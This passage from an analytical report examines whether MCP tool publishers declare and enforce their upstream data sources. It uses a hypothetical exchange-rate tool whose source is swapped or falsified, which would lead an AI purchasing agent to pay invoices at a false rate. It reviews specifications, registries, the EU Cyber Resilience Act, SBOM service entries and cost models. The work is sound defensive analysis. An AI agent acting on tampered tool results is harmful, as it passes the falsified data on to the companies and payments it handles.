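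### What current rules require

The MCP specification of July 2026 doesn't require anyone to declare an upstream source or a change of source. Under Model Context Protocol's rules for tools, a server that supports change notices should notify subscribed clients when its list of tools changes, but switching rate services doesn't change the list. The July version also introduced a field that tells clients how long they may treat certain responses as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires it on tool lists and some other responses, but not on tool results. A client therefore gets a freshness period for get_rate's description but not for the rate itself. A result can optionally include a modification time.

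The closest thing to a declaration of a tool's data source is openWorldHint, an optional true-or-false field for whether the tool deals with outside parties. It would be "true" for get_rate both before and after a swap. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that such fields can contain false values, and argues that if a field is useful only when it is true, the guarantee has to come from something that enforces it, such as network controls. Staff at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed further labels for trust and sensitivity, but the proposal was still a draft in March 2026. A working group is considering whether results should have labels too, and these could in principle name the source.

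SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July version as shifting security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. The official Registry also leaves security scanning to package registries and marketplaces, as Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains. Different publishers may list the same remote address under their own names. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume minimal or no moderation. The maintainers remove malware and spam but not servers with security vulnerabilities. The Registry also doesn't require publishers to declare upstream changes.

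Docker's MCP Catalog is stricter about code. Docker describes it as a curated collection of more than 300 servers. According to the *MCP Toolkit FAQs*, Docker builds most of them itself and attaches build provenance and a signed list of components. Docker (2025) also requires the entry for every server it builds to name an exact commit. A program looks for newer commits every night, and AI agents review the changes before people decide whether to accept them. The reviewers would see the new address if get_rate's publisher changed the default RATES_URL in the source code, but they would have no new commit to review if the rate service changed owners.

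The catalogue requires much less information about servers that someone else hosts. In Docker's contribution guide, the entry for such a server consists mainly of a description, an address, a connection type and a link to documentation. The list of tools stays empty because the server supplies it at run time. The guide doesn't require the publisher to name the data source or report a change to it.

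OWASP's separate list for MCP, which is still in beta, covers supply chains in its fourth item, *MCP04:2025*. The item is about third-party code. It covers the client programs that read document stores, but not the documents in those stores, and it recommends signatures, pinned versions, component lists and approved registries. Microsoft's *MCP04*, a guide to applying the item, also uses a code example, a hijacked software library. OWASP's advice isn't binding, and it doesn't ask publishers to declare live data sources or changes to them. It does tell operators to watch for plugins that contact unknown domains, but operators need a list of known domains to do that, and the item doesn't ask anyone to write one.

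The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the only law among these rules, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements will apply from 11 December 2027. The Act treats "remote data processing" as part of a product if the product can't perform one of its functions without it and the remote software was developed by the manufacturer or under the manufacturer's responsibility.

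A tool that looks up exchange rates can't work without them, so whether the Act covers the rate service depends on who developed it. If get_rate's publisher developed it, the Act covers the service together with the tool. The Act's introductory recitals give the similar example of an app that needs a database provided through the manufacturer's own service. If an independent company developed the rate service, the Act doesn't cover it, because the recitals exclude cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The Act may not cover a hosted get_rate at all if customers receive only a web address and no product. It also exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity, such as a volunteer's get_rate.

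The publisher of a covered tool still has to assess its risks, protect the integrity of the data it processes and take care when integrating third-party components. But the Act defines a component as software or hardware, so on this reading an independent feed of exchange rates isn't a component, and the publisher doesn't have to declare a change to it. If someone falsified rates in the publisher's own service, the publisher might have to report a severe incident to the authorities and inform affected users, but only after discovering the falsification.

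### Listing services in a bill of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's parts, normally with each one's name, version and supplier. If researchers find a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs for programs that contain that library. The Cyber Resilience Act will require an SBOM that covers at least the direct dependencies, though manufacturers won't have to publish it. Osorio notes in his talk that publishers can attach an SBOM to a container image but not to an npm or PyPI package.

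An ordinary SBOM for get_rate would list the library that sends the request to the rate service but not the rate service itself. CycloneDX, a widely used SBOM format that began at OWASP, also has a section for external services. An entry for get_rate could look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "services": [{
    "name": "Exchange rates",
    "provider": {
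      "name": "Example Rates Ltd",
      "contact": [{ "email": "support@rates.example" }]
    },
    "endpoints": ["https://rates.example/v1"],
    "x-trust-boundary": true,
    "data": [{ "flow": "outbound", "classification": "public" }],
    "properties": [
      { "name": "get_rate:signing-key", "value": "rates-key-1, sha256:..." },
      { "name": "get_rate:update-interval", "value": "1 minute" },
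      { "name": "get_rate:notify", "value": "maintainer@get-rate.example" }
    ]
  }]
}
```

CycloneDX has separate fields for the provider, its contact details and the address. The trust-boundary field records that get_rate relies on a system outside its publisher's control, and "outbound" means that data leaves the rate service. A service entry has no dedicated field for the signing key, the update interval or the person the rate service should notify before a change. The publisher can add these as free-form properties, but other people's programs won't be able to interpret them until publishers agree on property names.

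The Registry already has room for such an entry. The Model Context Protocol lets publishers add up to 4,096 bytes of their own data to a listing, and this entry takes fewer than 1,000, even with the full hash of the key. Publishers can't edit a published listing and have to submit a new version instead, so every declared change of source would leave a permanent record. But a publisher who didn't declare a change would leave no record of it.

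If a company sets its own RATES_URL, the publisher's entry describes only the default, so the company has to write an entry for the service it uses.

### What a declaration detects

A declaration can help detect a swap only if somebody compares it with what the tool does. The Registry's rule for files in MCPB, a package format for tool servers, shows how this can work. The publisher must state the file's hash. The Registry doesn't check the hash, but clients do before installation, according to the Model Context Protocol project's documentation.

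For get_rate, a program could check RATES_URL against the declared address or allow outgoing connections only to that address. Either would catch an attacker who changed only the setting. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* proposes that a registry do a related check before release, reading the source code to confirm that a tool contacts only what its publisher declared. This would catch a careless or dishonest publisher, but not a setting changed after installation.

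Tools that connect directly to a database are harder to check. Stacklok's *Network isolation* explains that the company's allow-list works for web traffic, but that these servers have to run without it. Many tools with a private upstream source connect this way, so their operators would need another way to enforce the declared address.

The declared key helps against a seized domain if the rate service signs its answers. The update interval lets a program detect a rate that hasn't changed for an hour when the service should update it every minute. Neither exposes a false rate that someone entered in the genuine database if the service keeps adjusting it in line with the market. In that case, the entry only gives the company a contact to call. The entry can remain accurate in every detail even if the rate service has a dishonest new owner who keeps the old name and key.

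A declaration can speed up the response to an attack even if it detects nothing. Once Sansec had named cdn.polyfill.io, a company with a complete inventory of services could have searched it to find every affected page in minutes. But an inventory doesn't show what happened next. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well different audit records answer six questions about an attack on an agent. It rates SBOMs as partly showing where the risk entered but not answering the other five questions, such as what triggered the harmful action and what damage followed. The paper uses this comparison to support its own alternative, which also records what an agent read and did, but the low rating for SBOMs seems fair. An inventory would show that the purchasing agent depends on rates.example, but not which invoices it paid at 1.1220.

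### Which software practices suit live data

Publishers already use several practices to vouch for code. They differ in how well they work for an exchange rate that changes every minute:

| Practice | Does it carry over to live data? | What it means for get_rate |
|---|---|---|
| Version lock | Not at all | Locking today's rate would make it wrong tomorrow. Only past closing rates can stay fixed. |
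| Signature | In altered form | The rate service has to sign every answer, with the query, the time and an expiry. |
| Build provenance | In altered form | The record has to show which quotes went into the rate and who approved any correction. |
| Bill of materials | In altered form | It lists providers and addresses, since a live rate has no version number to list. |
| Transparency log | Unchanged | A log can hold signed rates just as it holds signed packages, though somebody still has to look for contradictions. |
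| Independent rebuild | In altered form | Somebody else can recalculate the rate from the same quotes or compare it with another source, but small differences are normal. |
| Revocation | In altered form | Withdrawing a key works as before, but withdrawing a false rate also means finding the payments that used it. |

Most of the changes arise because a software publisher can check a release once and let everyone rely on that check for months, whereas a rate service has to check every new rate for as long as it runs.

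### Who pays and who bears the loss

The rate service pays for signing, the publisher pays for declaring, and the company that buys euros bears most of the loss from a false rate. Suppose a rate service has n customers, each of whom would lose L dollars in a swap, and the yearly chance of a swap is q. If signing prevents a fraction r of these losses, its expected benefit per year is

B = r × q × n × L

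If a swap would cost each of 1,000 customers $2,200, the chance of a swap is 1 percent, and signatures prevent half of the losses, B is $11,000. Signing is then worthwhile overall if it costs $4,000 a year. But if the rate service would bear only 10 percent of the losses, through refunds and lost business, signing saves it $1,100, which is less than the cost, so it has no financial reason to sign.

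Customers could each pay $4 more a year and still be $7 better off on average, but only if they check the signatures. If only 200 of the 1,000 do, the total benefit falls to $2,200, which is less than signing costs. Customers have little reason to build the checks before the service signs, and the service has little reason to sign until enough customers check. A contract that makes the rate service pay for more of the losses would help. In this example, signing would be worthwhile for the service only if it bore at least 36 percent of them.

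Declaring the data source takes much less work, but it has drawbacks. The publisher has to keep the entry up to date and may not want competitors to know its suppliers, and the entry gives attackers a list of domains to target. Voluntary fields also have a poor record so far. The Model Context Protocol post on hints reports that many servers ship without hints and that no client lets users filter tools by them.

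A catalogue can change this by refusing incomplete entries. For servers that Docker builds itself, its automated checks already reject entries without a commit, and its authoring tools fill in the commit so that publishers have little extra work. Docker could also require each entry to list the server's upstream services. To fill in the list, it could run the server in a test, record which domains it contacts and ask the publisher to confirm them. The test would miss domains that the server rarely contacts, but an incomplete list would still be better than an empty field. Remote servers would need a different rule, because Docker can't observe their connections.

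There appear to be no published figures on how many MCP servers declare their data sources, so both sides are partly guessing. A survey of the Registry could establish how many tools have a fixed source that the publisher knows. If most do, it would be hard to argue that publishers can't declare them. If most are search tools or connect to the user's own database, requiring publishers to declare sources would achieve little. Researchers could also collect declarations from willing publishers and compare them with the servers' actual connections six months later. If a third of the declarations were wrong by then, companies would do better to record the connections themselves.

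A trial could test whether declarations help anyone notice a swap. Researchers would give half of the volunteer companies a service entry and notices of changes. They would then secretly replace every company's rate source with a test service and count how many companies notice within a day. They would need about 60 companies in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 30 percent in the share that notice. The trial would have to include altered records as well as changed addresses, because testing only changed addresses would make declarations look more useful than they are.

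The most useful figure for evaluating signing would be the share of customers who verify signatures when a data service offers them. In the example above, signing breaks even only if at least 364 of the 1,000 customers verify them.
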